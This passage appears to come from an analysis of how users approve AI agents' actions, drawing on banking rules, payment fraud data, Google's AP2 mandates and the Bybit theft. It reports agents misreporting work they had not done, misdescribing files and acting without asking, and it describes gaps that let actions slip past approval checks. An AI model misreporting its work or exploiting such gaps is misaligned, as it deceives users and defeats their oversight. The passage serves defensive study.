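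Some users keep certain decisions for themselves. Vorwerck (2026) interviewed customers for *Running auto mode in production*, published on Anthropic's website. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, had set auto mode not to approve messages or e-mails to other people. An engineer at the software company Gusto switched auto mode off when working on live infrastructure and checked each call by hand. People may read prompts more carefully when there are fewer of them, although the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

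### Codes tied to an amount and a payee

Banks have much longer experience of tying an approval to a specific action. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets the rules for "dynamic linking". When somebody pays online, the bank must show them the amount and the payee. The authorisation code must be specific to both, and changing either invalidates it. The bank must also protect the displayed information from tampering, because otherwise the payer could see one payment while the code authorises another.

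If the final amount of a card payment isn't known in advance, the regulation lets the code cover the maximum that the payer agreed to. For a batch of payments, the code covers the total and the list of payees. Taken literally, this means that money could be moved from one payee on the list to another without invalidating the code. A classifier that approved a batch of an agent's calls by their total would have the same weakness.

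A bank can also skip the check for later payments in a series if the amount and payee stay the same. This works for rent because the amount and payee describe nearly all of what the payment does. The recipient and file name describe less of what the daily customer e-mail does.

### When the payer is deceived

According to the latest joint fraud report by the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank, which covers payments from 2022 to 2024, fraud in the European Economic Area came to €4.2 billion in 2024, about 0.002% of the value of all transactions (EBA, 2025). Payments that used strong customer authentication, a set of checks that includes dynamic linking, generally had less fraud. The difference was clear for cards but less so for credit transfers, in which the payer tells the bank to send money to another account.

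The Paypers' *What PSD3 and PSR change for fraud prevention* (2026) reports that authenticated card payments have about half the fraud rate of unauthenticated ones. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of linking, because strong authentication also requires two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a phone. The two groups of payments also differ in other ways, since banks may skip authentication for payments that look safe and sellers outside Europe often don't use it.

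Credit transfers show more clearly that linking can't stop criminals from deceiving a payer into approving a payment. Payment Expert's *Credit transfer fraud losses hit €2.5bn* (2025) reports from the same study that criminals manipulated the payer in more than half of credit-transfer fraud by value. A caller might pose as the bank and persuade somebody to move their savings to a "safe" account. The victim sees the correct amount and payee and enters a valid code, and the bank sends exactly the payment that the victim approved. The caller lied about who controls the account and why the money needs to move, and the code doesn't cover either.

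The customer file with undisclosed e-mail addresses fails in the same way. In card fraud, by contrast, the fraudster usually issues the payment order without the cardholder, using stolen card details, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025). Authentication can stop this because the fraudster needs an approval that only the cardholder can give.

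Customers bore about 85% of the €2.2 billion lost through credit transfers in 2024, mainly because scammers had tricked them into making the payments themselves. A person who is deceived into giving a valid approval can therefore bear the loss. Applicants for tax rulings also bear the risk of wrong facts, but they supply those facts themselves. If an agent misleads its user with a false description, the user's signed approval could become evidence against them.

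Since October 2025, European banks have had to compare the payee's name with the account number before the customer authorises a transfer. The Paypers' *Staying ahead of modern payment fraud* describes this check as very effective against honest mistakes but less so against organised fraud, because criminals can use accounts whose names match. A planned EU regulation would also require both the sending and receiving banks to monitor payments as they happen.

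### Signed mandates for agents that shop

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses linking for purchases by AI agents. The user signs a mandate, a machine-readable record of what the agent may buy. A mandate can cover one particular purchase, or it can be open and set limits, such as the permitted sellers, the currency and a budget. The agent presents the mandate with the purchase, and software checks that the purchase fits the mandate before the payment goes ahead. With an open mandate, the user doesn't have to be present when the agent buys.

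Kodathala and colleagues tested the reference version that Google publishes for developers. The signed limits held against every attack they tried. An agent couldn't redirect a payment by adding a misleading seller name, because the software matches sellers by identifier, not name. It also couldn't use a mandate for one seller to pay another.

Researchers found two gaps around AP2's signed mandate. First, the budget limits total spending only if the developer's software records what the agent has already spent. Otherwise, an agent with a $100 budget could make two $60 purchases, since each is within the limit. Second, the sample approval screen shows the name the seller chose, while the signature covers the seller's identifier, so two different sellers can look the same to the user. AP2's specification already asks developers to use a trusted display, so the second gap is a fault in the sample,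 not in the signed mandate.

In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The people approving transfers saw one transaction on their screens and signed another. Bybit required several people to sign, but this gave little protection because the false display misled all of them. The signatures were valid for the transaction that went through, so comparing the signatures with that transaction would have revealed nothing wrong. Kodathala and colleagues' proof for Agent Step-Up excludes this kind of failure only by assumption.

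In October 2026, Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent runtimes, the software frameworks developers use to run agents, and judged that none produced an approval record that a third party could verify.

### What users complain about

Users mostly discover a false account afterwards, when they check the work. In the Reddit study by Mittal and colleagues, agents misstated their own actions in 679 of the 6,623 reported failures (10.3%), typically by reporting work they hadn't done. These complaints are mostly about reports made after an action, whereas an advance ruling depends on a description given before it. In another 3.2% of failures, agents misstated the condition of the files or systems they were working in. Such an error could easily enter a request for a ruling, because an agent that is wrong about what a file contains will describe it wrongly.

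The 10.3%, like the 11.5% for agents that strayed from the expected course, is a share of complaints, not a failure rate. Mittal and colleagues used a language model to find the complaints. When they checked its labels against human ones, the model had found about two thirds of the failures that the human readers did, with few false positives, so the count of 679 is probably too low even for these forums.

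Users made 276 complaints that an agent had taken a serious step without asking, and 81 that it had asked unnecessarily. This suggests that users who post about their agents don't see needless questions as the main problem. It doesn't prove that users want more prompts, since people are more likely to post about an unwanted deletion than an unwanted question.

Users may also find it harder to discover a misdescription made before an action than one made afterward. If an agent says it updated 15 files, the user can open them and find the one it missed. But a user who approved sending a file "with names removed" may have no reason to open it again, and the contractor may never mention the column of e-mail addresses left in it. In the survey that accompanied the Reddit study, the failures experienced users rated most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice.
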